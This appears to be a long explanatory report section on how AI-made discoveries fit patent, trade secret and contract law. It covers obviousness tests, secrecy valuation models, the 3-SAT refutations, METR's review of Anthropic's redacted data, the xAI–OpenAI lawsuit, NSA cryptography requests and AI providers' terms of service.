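Most of these applications are for inventions in AI, such as a new way to train a model. A patent on a battery that a company used a model to design wouldn't normally appear in either count, so the figures don't measure how many inventions AI has made. They are also out of date because applications are published after an 18-month delay. Many of those published in 2025 date from 2023 or early 2024, before AI agents did much research.

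Counts of AI patents depend heavily on definitions. WIPO counted more than 435,000 new AI patent families in 2025, while IFI CLAIMS counted 209,518 applications. Neither total is a good measure of value. Only about 9% of WIPO's generative AI families in 2025 covered two or more jurisdictions. This is partly because Chinese applicants, who file most of the world's generative AI patents, usually file only at home. Some owners may later extend their newer patents abroad, but until they do, a company in Germany can use an invention patented only in China without paying anyone.

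### When the skilled person has an AI

To be patented, an invention must not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in its field. In 1851, the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of metal or wood, because any skilled mechanic could have made the change. The more capable this hypothetical person is, the more inventions are obvious and the fewer patents the patent office should grant.

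Courts have a lot of freedom in deciding what the skilled person can do. *Everything Is Obvious* (Abbott, 2019) describes a lawsuit between Mobil and Amoco over catalysts for refining oil. Mobil's expert testified that the skilled person would have a bachelor's degree, which would make Mobil's patents easier to defend, while Amoco's expert argued for a doctorate. The court decided on a master's degree.

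Abbott argues that courts should also consider the technology that people in the field use. If ordinary chemists have an AI model that can search all known catalysts and test variations, the skilled person should have one too. Once inventive machines do most of the research in a field, Abbott would define the skilled person as a machine. The bar for a patent would then rise with every improvement in AI. At the limit, everything would be obvious and patents in their present form would end.

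When examiners judge obviousness, they may consider only earlier work that comes from the inventor's field or is relevant to the inventor's problem, because nobody can read everything. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that this limit would make little sense if the skilled person were an AI that could search the literature of every field. An electrolyte might then be obvious because of an old paper on food preservatives.

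An examiner could apply the new standard by testing whether ordinary machines can reproduce the invention, for example by giving a widely used model all the public information in the field and a day to work on the problem. If two models dominated the field, Abbott would prefer to refuse a patent only if the invention was obvious to both. In the earlier battery example, a rival's model found the same electrolyte three months after the first did. That would be strong evidence of obviousness under this test, and courts already treat near-simultaneous invention as relevant.

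The test would be more objective than asking a jury to imagine a chemist, but it would be difficult to run fairly. Lawsuits can begin ten years after a patent application, when the relevant model may no longer exist and newer ones have been trained on the patent. The patent office would have to keep old models in working order or test every invention before publishing it. The wording of the prompt also matters, because mentioning the right family of salts reveals much of the answer. If a model finds the mixture in one run out of 200, someone still has to decide whether that makes it obvious.

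A higher bar for patents would apply to everyone, including inventors who don't use AI. A chemist who spent five years finding an electrolyte at a laboratory bench would get no patent if a standard model could have found it in a day. Access to a model is cheap, so the chemist could rent one next time. But losing the patent would hurt a small firm without a factory more than an established manufacturer, because the small firm may need the patent to attract investors or to license its invention, while the manufacturer can profit from being first to market.

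Companies with better models than everyone else would still get patents. Abbott expects patentable inventions to require unusual insight, machines that outperform the standard ones or, most likely, data that isn't public. Suppose an AI company's unreleased model is six months ahead of the models its customers can rent. The company could patent inventions that its customers would have made with the rented models six months later, and keep the customers from using them until the patents expired, nearly 20 years later.

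Abbott welcomes the resulting race to build better machines as good for innovation, and thinks a higher bar for patents would counter consolidation by excluding inventions that were going to happen anyway. A higher bar would plausibly reduce the total number of patents, which would shrink portfolios and thin out patent thickets, but it could also leave the leading AI companies with a larger share of the patents that remained.

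A more direct test would be whether an invention would have appeared without the inducement of a patent. In 1966, the Supreme Court described the aim of patent law as rewarding inventions that would not have. Abbott notes that almost any invention would appear eventually, so for the test to be workable, judges would have to estimate how much sooner the patent brought it about. An invention that everyone else's model would have reached six months later would probably fail. But estimating when an invention would have appeared without the patent is at least as hard as imagining a skilled chemist.

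### Limits on machine-scale patenting

In the 1990s, faster DNA sequencing overwhelmed the US patent office by letting applicants file for patents on huge numbers of short gene fragments. The office estimated that one examiner would need more than 90 years to review the backlog. According to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, the office successfully pushed for a stricter rule requiring applicants to explain what the gene was for. That worked because sequencing machines could read a gene without revealing its purpose. An AI model can suggest a use for whatever it invents, so the same rule would probably stop very few applications now.

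The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) restricts how governments can limit patents. It requires members of the World Trade Organization to grant patents for inventions that are new, involve an inventive step and can be used in industry, and to let those patents last at least 20 years from filing. It also forbids discrimination between fields of technology. A country that granted five-year patents for software and 20-year patents for drugs would therefore almost certainly break the treaty. Governments can more easily make the test for obviousness stricter, because TRIPS doesn't define how large an inventive step has to be.

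De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest charging higher application fees to companies with more patents. Suppose the fee rises by $10 for each patent a company already owns. Its first 100 patents would cost about $50,000 altogether, and its first 10,000 about $500 million. This would discourage companies from patenting trivial inventions, and no one would have to decide whether an AI had made them. But if a company divided the 10,000 patents among 100 subsidiaries, the bill would drop to about $5 million. To prevent this, the patent office would need to count patents under common control together. Even then, the fee would do little about litigation firms that each own only a few patents.

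Governments could use renewal fees to get some patents to end early while still offering everyone the minimum term of 20 years. Many countries already let a patent lapse if its owner doesn't pay to renew it. If the fees rose steeply after the first few years, the owner of a cheap software invention might give up the patent early, while a drug company would keep paying. But a very high fee might count as an attempt to evade the treaty, and a rich company could pay to keep a patent whose main value was blocking a rival.

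A more radical suggestion is to certify the machine instead of examining every invention. The owner would show the patent office that the machine reliably produces new and non-obvious inventions. The office would then presume that its later inventions were valid, check a random sample and re-examine the machine after any major change. In return for quick approval, the patents would be weaker, perhaps expiring sooner or requiring the owner to license them to anyone on fair and reasonable terms. Owners could still send their best inventions through the ordinary process.

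Because this route is voluntary, companies would have no reason to disguise AI inventions as human ones. Special rules for a category of patents usually encourage such disguises. When the US office announced an extra review for business-method patents in 2000, applicants rewrote their applications to avoid the category. But certification would require the office to re-examine machines constantly, because AI developers now release major new models within months of each other. Testing a machine in advance also can't establish that an invention is new, since novelty depends on what everyone else has published by the day of filing. De Rassenfosse and colleagues concede that easier approval would probably make portfolios and thickets worse, and that shorter terms might violate TRIPS unless governments created a new kind of right that wasn't a patent.

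They also imagine a world in which AI has made every useful drug molecule known, or easy for anyone to find. Nobody could invent a drug any more, but somebody would still have to pay for trials. The government could auction the exclusive right to test and sell each molecule, as it auctions radio frequencies. TRIPS would probably allow this, because it requires patents only for new inventions and these molecules would already be public.

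An auction could strengthen the company that already dominates a market. Suppose an established drug earns its maker $100 million a year. If a newcomer sold a better one, the newcomer would earn $40 million a year and the established company's profit would fall to $50 million. Because the established company would lose more than the newcomer would gain, it could outbid the newcomer for the better molecule and then never develop it. The government could prevent this by cancelling the right if the winner didn't begin trials by a deadline, although a company could still run the trials slowly.

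Some countries already protect testing separately from invention. Abbott points to the period of market exclusivity after a drug's approval, when competitors can't sell their own versions. In the United States it lasts 12 years for biologics, medicines made from living organisms. The period doesn't depend on who or what invented the medicine, or on whether the molecule was obvious. Extending this approach to other products with expensive safety tests would address the free-good problem without giving a 20-year right to every idea a machine produces. It would suit products such as the electrolyte only if regulators already approved them before sale.

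These limits would affect only companies that want patents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that well-funded owners who can't get patents on AI's discoveries may keep the discoveries secret.

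## Keeping discoveries secret instead of patenting them

A company that keeps a discovery secret doesn't need a human inventor, a patentable idea or an examiner's approval, and it publishes nothing. The battery manufacturer could sell batteries containing its new electrolyte without telling anyone the recipe. Its advantage would last until somebody leaked the recipe, worked it out from the product or discovered it independently.

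### What trade secret law covers

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue under American federal law over stolen trade secrets, and nearly every state has a similar law. To be protected, a company must take reasonable steps to keep its information secret, such as using confidentiality agreements and limiting who can open the files. A manufacturer that emailed its recipe to every supplier without such an agreement would probably lose that protection.

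The holder of a trade secret can sue anyone who gets it by improper means, or who uses or reveals it knowing that someone else got it that way. Improper means include theft, bribery, hacking and breaking a promise of confidence. Courts sometimes treat other conduct as improper too. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), two photographers had taken pictures of a half-built DuPont chemical plant from the air, and the pictures could reveal a secret process. The photographers hadn't trespassed, but a federal appeals court held that DuPont could sue them because the company couldn't reasonably be expected to put a roof over a construction site.

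The 2016 Act and European Union law both expressly allow independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a rival may analyse a battery it has bought. But if the manufacturer's secret is a heating step in the factory, the rival might learn very little about it from the finished battery. Secrecy therefore suits processes better than products. A method for training an AI model is more like the heating step, because customers see only the model's outputs. Rivals can still learn something by training their own models on those outputs, which is called distillation.

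A decision to keep an invention secret is hard to reverse. In the United States, an inventor who starts selling an invention generally has one year to apply for a patent, and in *Helsinn v. Teva* (2019) the Supreme Court held that even a confidential sale can start that one-year period. A rival who later makes the same discovery may patent it. The earlier user then has a defence only if it had used the invention commercially for at least a year before the rival applied. In the earlier example, a rival's model found the same electrolyte after three months. If the rival applied for a patent at once, the first manufacturer could lose the right to use its own recipe, because it had no batteries on sale yet.

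In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court considered whether trade secret law undermines patents by encouraging inventors to hide their work. The Court saw little danger because it thought few people with a patentable invention would give up the much stronger protection of a patent. If someone did, it reasoned, another person would probably make the same discovery fairly soon.

### What firms say they rely on

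Surveys of companies don't support the Court's view of what inventors prefer. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Managers estimated the percentage of their laboratories' innovations for which each method of protection had been effective. The table gives the averages.

| Method | New products | New processes |
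|---|---|---|
| Being first to market | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Manufacturing capability | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Secrecy had ranked much lower for products in a similar survey a decade earlier. The managers' reasons for not patenting included what a patent discloses and how easily rivals can legally invent around it. Many of their companies still applied for patents to block competitors or to have something to trade in negotiations.

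*Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) uses a nationally representative survey of American companies from 2008 to 2015. Companies again considered patents less important than trade secrets. But the minority of companies that patent accounted for the vast majority of research spending, and large companies used every kind of protection more. Companies evidently combine patents and secrecy more often than the phrase "patent or secret" suggests. For example, a company might patent a molecule and keep the method of making it secret.

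Both surveys record managers' opinions, and managers who think secrecy works have probably used it for the things that are easiest to hide. The surveys also predate automated research, so they can't show how well secrecy works when a competitor can rent a model and ask it the same question.

### When a secret is worth more than a patent

A small model helps with that question. Suppose a discovery would earn *p* a year if nobody else could use it. The interest rate is *r*, and the profit shrinks at a yearly rate *q* as newer products replace it. A patent lasts *T* years but delivers only a fraction *k* of the full profit, because rivals find ways around it and courts sometimes strike it down. It is worth

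*kp × (1 − e^(−(r+q)T)) / (r + q)*

A secret earns the full profit until it gets out, after which it earns nothing. If *h* is the yearly rate at which secrets leak or rivals rediscover them, the secret is worth

*p / (r + q + h)*

The second formula adds the three rates together because each reduces the value of future profit in the same way. An *h* of 0.5 means a secret lasts two years on average. The table uses an interest rate of 5%, a 20-year patent and a *k* of 0.5.

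| Discovery | *q* | *h* | Patent | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting, hard to rediscover | 0 | 0.05 | 6.3*p* | 10*p* |
| Lasting, easy to rediscover | 0 | 0.5 | 6.3*p* | 1.8*p* |
| Short-lived, easy to rediscover | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91*p* | 0.95*p* |
| Short-lived, rediscovered within months | 0.5 | 2 | 0.91*p* | 0.39*p* |

For a discovery that never becomes obsolete, patenting is better than secrecy unless *h* is below about 0.11, meaning the secret would last at least nine years on average. For a short-lived discovery, the last years of a patent are worth almost nothing, so the inventor loses little by giving them up. When *k* is 0.5 and products become obsolete quickly, secrecy is better whenever *h* is less than *r* + *q*.

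AI can make either option more attractive. Patents gain if *h* rises because rivals with similar models can repeat a search in a weekend, while secrecy gains if *q* rises because better products keep arriving. If both rates rise in the same proportion, the choice hardly changes, but both options are worth less. AI can also reduce *k*, by making inventions look obvious or by leaving no human who conceived them. For the lasting, easily rediscovered discovery, *k* would have to fall below about 0.14 for secrecy to be the better choice. A theorem, or an algorithm that counts as an abstract idea, has a *k* of zero, so its discoverer can only keep it secret or give it away.

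It is too pessimistic to assume that a secret becomes worthless once a single rival finds it. The rival will probably keep it secret too, and the two companies can then share the market. If the original discoverer kept 30% of its profit after the rival found the secret, the short-lived, easily rediscovered secret would be worth about 1.2*p*, comfortably more than the patent.

The model also uses one value of *h* for everyone, but a discovery that needed the world's best AI model is safe from rivals until they have one as good. The leader therefore has a lower *h* than its followers and more reason to choose secrecy. This may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic own far fewer patents than Samsung and Tencent, though young companies usually have fewer patents anyway.

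### Two refutations in October 2026

Two AI companies provided an example of rediscovery in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of determining whether *n* on-off switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the work had to grow exponentially in the worst case, whatever the method. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this hypothesis.

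OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Anthropic described OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. Both companies had their results checked by computer in the formal language Lean.

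Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens to find the algorithm. At the $25 per million Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6 output, they would cost $350. The internal model probably costs more to run, and the figure leaves out any failed attempts, but a company with a good enough model could evidently afford to look for other people's secrets.

If either company had tried to keep the algorithm secret, the secret would have lasted only days. But neither had much reason to try, because the algorithm has no commercial use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm beats trying every combination only on problems with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. The case is therefore evidence of how fast rivals rediscover things, but not of when companies choose secrecy.

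It is also weak evidence about *h*. Suppose the two discoveries came within ten days of each other, although OpenAI's announcement date doesn't settle when its model found the proof. If rivals rediscover things at a rate of 0.5 a year, a particular discovery has about a 1.4% chance of being repeated within ten days, so one or two such coincidences would be normal among 100 comparable discoveries. We can't work out the rate from the coincidences people notice, because nobody can count the secrets that only one company has found.

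The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also an obvious target, because every company with an AI model that was good at mathematics had reason to try it on famous open problems. Far fewer would think to ask for an electrolyte that works in one manufacturer's cells. Improvements in training AI models are probably more like the mathematical case, since all the leading laboratories want them and start from much the same literature.

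Rivals can also learn something useful without learning the secret. OpenAI said that it began work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), it used an unreleased model and roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost in the millions of dollars, and had a proof to announce a week later. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same equations. Even without any mathematical detail, the rumours would have been valuable, because OpenAI could infer from them that the problems were worth an expensive search. A battery company that stopped buying a common ingredient might give its rivals the same kind of hint.

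### Secrecy about AI research

An AI company's most valuable secrets are probably about how to build better AI. The evaluation group METR saw some of Anthropic's in the autumn of 2026, under an arrangement described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information.

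Anthropic removed key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, all of which readers would need to judge how long the acceleration can last. Without them, the public case rests mostly on benchmark scores. METR found that these had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when it included other developers' models. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

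Even the benchmark evidence depended on access to the scores of unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. A company that uses its best models internally before releasing them can therefore hide how fast it is progressing without hiding anything about its methods. The public learns what these models can do when the company decides to announce something, as it did with the 3-SAT algorithm.

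*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

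Both versions could be accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but the difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Outsiders who had only the public August report couldn't have known how close the judgment was.

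### Researchers who change employers

Trade secrets also spread when employees change jobs. Bryan and Williams describe employee mobility as one way research benefits companies that didn't pay for it, because employers often can't stop trained staff from leaving. This is particularly hard to stop in California, where many leading AI companies are based, because the state's courts won't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

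The main test of trade secret law for AI laboratories has been a lawsuit that Elon Musk's xAI filed against OpenAI in September 2025, after several xAI employees had left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

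The second version focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Musk's company argued that OpenAI wanted to learn how xAI had trained its Grok 4 model. Lin rejected this too, on June 15. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that companies routinely ask candidates about past work, and that a contrary ruling could expose employers to a lawsuit whenever they asked. OpenAI said that Li had never worked for it and that it had never acquired xAI's secrets. The dismissal was final in her court, but xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI's separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was continuing in June.

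Some American courts will stop a worker from taking a job if the work would inevitably involve a former employer's secrets. OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI was relying on this idea and that California doesn't recognise it. Mondaq cites *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), in which a California court held that having a trade secret without using it isn't misappropriation. Federal judges also won't assume that a company used a secret merely because it hired people who knew it.

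If xAI's lawsuit had got further, the company would have had to show what went into OpenAI's models. The law firm Beck Reed Riden expects proof of use to be among the hardest questions in such cases (*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*). A better way to choose training examples might improve a model's answers without leaving any recognisable mark on them, whereas a copied design for a machine part looks like the original. The plaintiff would need the rival's code and training records, and a judge is unlikely to order a company to hand those over on suspicion alone.

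Companies do better when they can trace files. The self-driving car company Waymo accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to start a company that Uber then bought. Uber settled during the trial in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Trade secret law therefore gives AI companies reasonable protection against someone who takes the model weights, but much less against someone who remembers which experiments failed. In the earlier model of a technological lead, this weaker protection for remembered knowledge keeps *d*, the leader's yearly loss to diffusion, from falling very low. A Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI would lower *d* by making it riskier to hire from competitors.

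### Secrecy backed by the state

Governments sometimes want discoveries kept secret too. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*. The agency also wanted any further work to be done by a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography.

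In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't check this claim while the findings remain secret.

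The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully but shouldn't slow down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, is a good precedent for this worry. Mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out its principles in the early 1970s. GCHQ kept them secret until 1997, but American academics had rediscovered and published them by 1977.

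The model of secrecy gives a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose others find a weakness at a rate of 0.5 a year, and replacing the weak system everywhere takes three years. The chance that the weakness will stay secret until the replacement is finished is about 22%. If secrecy keeps out the researchers who would have designed the replacement, so that the work takes five years, the chance falls to 8%. Secrecy still helps if it allows time for repairs that are actually under way, but an agency that also breaks codes may have less reason to hurry them.

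In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross studied a much larger programme of state secrecy. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders covering more than 11,000 patent applications. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

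The orders seem to have succeeded in keeping sensitive technology out of public view. But companies that had received them shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and this shift outlasted the orders, continuing until at least 1960, some 15 years after the war. Secrecy also held back the commercial use of the inventions and reduced follow-on innovation.

Officials chose these technologies because they mattered to the war, and demand for some of them would have changed in 1945 with or without secrecy, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain. The wartime inventions were also spread across many companies, and the orders ended at a fairly predictable point. A restriction on AI research into cryptography would involve a few companies and might have no natural end.

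The United States still has a law of this kind, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and several thousand orders are in force under it. It applies only to inventions in patent applications, so the law doesn't cover an AI company that never applies for a patent. That may be one reason the NSA made a request. A request is easier to refuse than an order, but it leaves less for a court or the public to examine. If the companies had agreed to this one, knowledge of how to break widely used codes would have been confined to a small group of their employees and an intelligence agency, which is a more worrying concentration of power than a patent on a battery.

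### Security and accountability

The security case for secrecy is strongest when a discovery is easier to misuse than to defend against. A company that publishes a way to break into widely used software makes it available to any criminal and can't take it back. Publishing a much cheaper way to train powerful models could help states and companies that would use them recklessly. Anthropic says it made its redactions because the evidence could speed up other developers. That reason makes sense for a company that thinks fast progress is dangerous, but a company that cared only about staying ahead would want the same redactions.

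Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that officials shouldn't take claims about the harm of disclosure at face value. They write about software that makes decisions on loans or job applications, and treat those who run it as agents of the public. These agents may use secrecy to hide errors, bias or lack of effort. Their example is a program Amazon developed to screen job applicants, which turned out to disadvantage women. Cofone and Strandburg don't want to leave the decision about disclosure to the people with the secret, because those people are also the ones who say how harmful disclosure would be.

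They also argue that disclosure can be partial, because a competitor, a rejected applicant and a voter need different information. A lender could publish how often its software wrongly rejects people in different groups without revealing how the software works. If the pattern looked suspicious, the lender would have to explain it or disclose more. Similarly, an AI company could publish how much faster its research was going without publishing the methods responsible. The comparison isn't perfect, because a rival could learn something from that number. If OpenAI knew that a competitor's research had sped up threefold, it would look harder for the cause, as it did when it heard that the mathematical problems had been solved.

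Still, secrecy probably does less to slow the leading rivals than to keep everyone else uninformed. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar models, hire from the same pool of researchers and reached the same mathematical result within days or weeks of each other. Regulators, academics and voters have no internal models they could use to rediscover what a company knows. For someone worried about the concentration of power, this is the main argument against keeping the pace of AI research secret, because the state and voters can't check a lead they don't know about.

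METR's work at Anthropic was a compromise of the kind Cofone and Strandburg recommend, in which a trusted group sees the secrets and the public gets its conclusions. It depended on the company's goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

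Employees are another possible check on secrecy. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whistleblowers can counterbalance trade secrecy when governments are reluctant to act. She notes that courts have denied defendants access to the code behind evidence used to convict them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But an employee who reported only that a company's research had doubled in speed might not be protected, because that isn't illegal.

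Congress could obtain the evidence METR saw without a whistleblower, by subpoenaing Anthropic. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed this, and Mowshowitz endorses it. A committee could read the material in private, which would keep it from competitors while giving elected officials the bottleneck analysis and forecasts that the public report lacks.

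## Terms of service and royalties on users' discoveries

A company that rents an AI model has a contract with the model's owner, and the two can use that contract to settle questions that patent and copyright law leave open. Suppose nobody can patent the battery manufacturer's electrolyte because no chemist conceived it, and copyright doesn't cover the recipe. The manufacturer and the model owner can still agree that only the manufacturer may use the recipe and that it will pay the model owner 3% of its battery sales.

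The US Supreme Court enforced a similar bargain in *Aronson v. Quick Point Pencil* (1979). Jane Aronson designed a keyholder and applied for a patent, and a manufacturer agreed to pay her 5% of sales, or 2.5% if she had no patent within five years. The patent office rejected her application, and competitors copied the keyholder. The manufacturer later sued to stop paying, but the Court ruled that it had to pay for as long as it sold the product.

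Her competitors had no contract with her, so they owed her nothing. Similarly, the battery manufacturer's contract doesn't bind a rival that finds the electrolyte with another company's model.

### What the terms allow

The leading AI companies don't claim their users' discoveries. In its *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals, OpenAI gives users its "right, title, and interest, if any" in what its models produce. It says "if any" because it may have no rights to give. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, and the transfer doesn't cover that output. If two battery makers get the same recipe from ChatGPT, each owns its copy of the answer, and neither can use that ownership to stop the other from using the recipe.

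The table compares several sets of terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, represents the companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Terms | Who owns the outputs? | May users build competing models with them? | What may the provider do with users' data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | User | No | Train on it unless the user opts out |
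| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | Customer | No, with limited exceptions | Not use it to improve services unless the customer agrees |
| Anthropic, businesses (June 2025) | Customer | No, unless Anthropic approves | Not train on it |
| Google, Gemini for developers (May 2024) | Google claims no ownership | No | Improve products with data from unpaid use, but not from paid use |
| DeepSeek-R1 weights (January 2025) | DeepSeek claims no ownership | Yes | Nothing, if users run the model on their own computers |

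Some of these terms are old, but their main points still hold. OpenAI's newer business agreement, dated January 2026, still gives outputs to the customer, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's business terms were still dated June 2025 in October 2026. ConductAtlas's more recent summary of Google's terms describes the same ban on competing models and distinction between paid and unpaid use.

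The data column matters to anyone with a secret. Since 2025, individual Claude users have had to choose whether Anthropic may train on their chats, and Anthropic keeps the data of those who agree for five years (MacRumors, *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats*, 2025). Anthropic could train on the electrolyte recipe if a chemist who has agreed to this pastes it into a personal account, but it promises not to train on data from the chemist's business account.

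In its 2025 business agreement, OpenAI promised to keep customers' confidential information secret, but generally limited its total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a manufacturer paid OpenAI $200,000 in that period, and an ordinary security failure exposed a recipe worth $100 million a year. The manufacturer could recover at most $200,000, unless it could show gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A large customer might negotiate a higher limit.

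### The ban on building competitors

Some of the bans on competing models also restrict what customers may do with discoveries, although the bans are usually discussed in connection with distillation. Anthropic's business customers may not use its services to "build a competing product or service", according to the clause in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. If a customer used Claude to discover a better way to train AI models, this wording could stop the customer from using the discovery in a rival to Claude.

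*Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* bars Anthropic's customers from using Claude's outputs to train competing models. Anthropic says that models trained on these outputs may lack Claude's safety measures, and that customers shouldn't use Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors. Customers may train models that don't compete with Anthropic's, including narrower tools such as programs that sort content or detect anomalies. But the policy is hard to apply because it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models," which could describe most such training.

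What counts as "competing" can also change as the AI companies enter new fields. OpenAI offers AI models and tools for the life sciences under the name Rosalind, and in October 2026 it bought Orchestra Bio, whose platform helps companies manage drug development (*OpenAI acquires Orchestra Bio*). A start-up that used OpenAI's outputs to build a model for designing drugs might have had no conflict with OpenAI a few years earlier, but could now be a competitor without having changed its business.

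Some specialised scientific models have much tighter terms. Google DeepMind lets academics download the weights of *AlphaFold 3*, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, but forbids any commercial use of the weights or the outputs. Users of its free online version can't put the results into software that screens potential drugs, according to EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute. Google DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, designs drugs commercially, so these terms keep a valuable use of the model within the same corporate group.

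Model weights that anyone can download may carry similar restrictions. The AI company InstaDeep has an open model licence whose definition of non-commercial use excludes supporting the development of a product for sale. A battery maker would need to check the licence before relying on a downloaded model, even if it kept all its data in-house.

### OpenAI's proposal to share in discoveries

On January 18, 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She wrote that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery and energy, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing" would let companies share in the value created. Outcome-based pricing charges customers according to the result instead of the amount of computing they use.

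This might appeal to OpenAI because a share of customers' discoveries could let it earn more without adding computing power at the same rate. According to the same post, its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue therefore stayed at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Friar suggested, as an example, that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology, according to The Information. The publication wrote in its headline that OpenAI planned to take a cut of customers' discoveries, and some users concluded that this included theirs.

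Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that it didn't. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he said Friar had been referring to large organisations' interest in licensing or IP-based partnerships. He added that OpenAI had no such arrangements yet, and that any would be negotiated with a particular company and wouldn't affect individual users.

On February 3, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company could cover a drug company's AI costs in exchange for a royalty on its discoveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He added that no such partnerships existed. Under such a deal, OpenAI would be more like an investor than a company charging for access, since it would lose money if the research failed.

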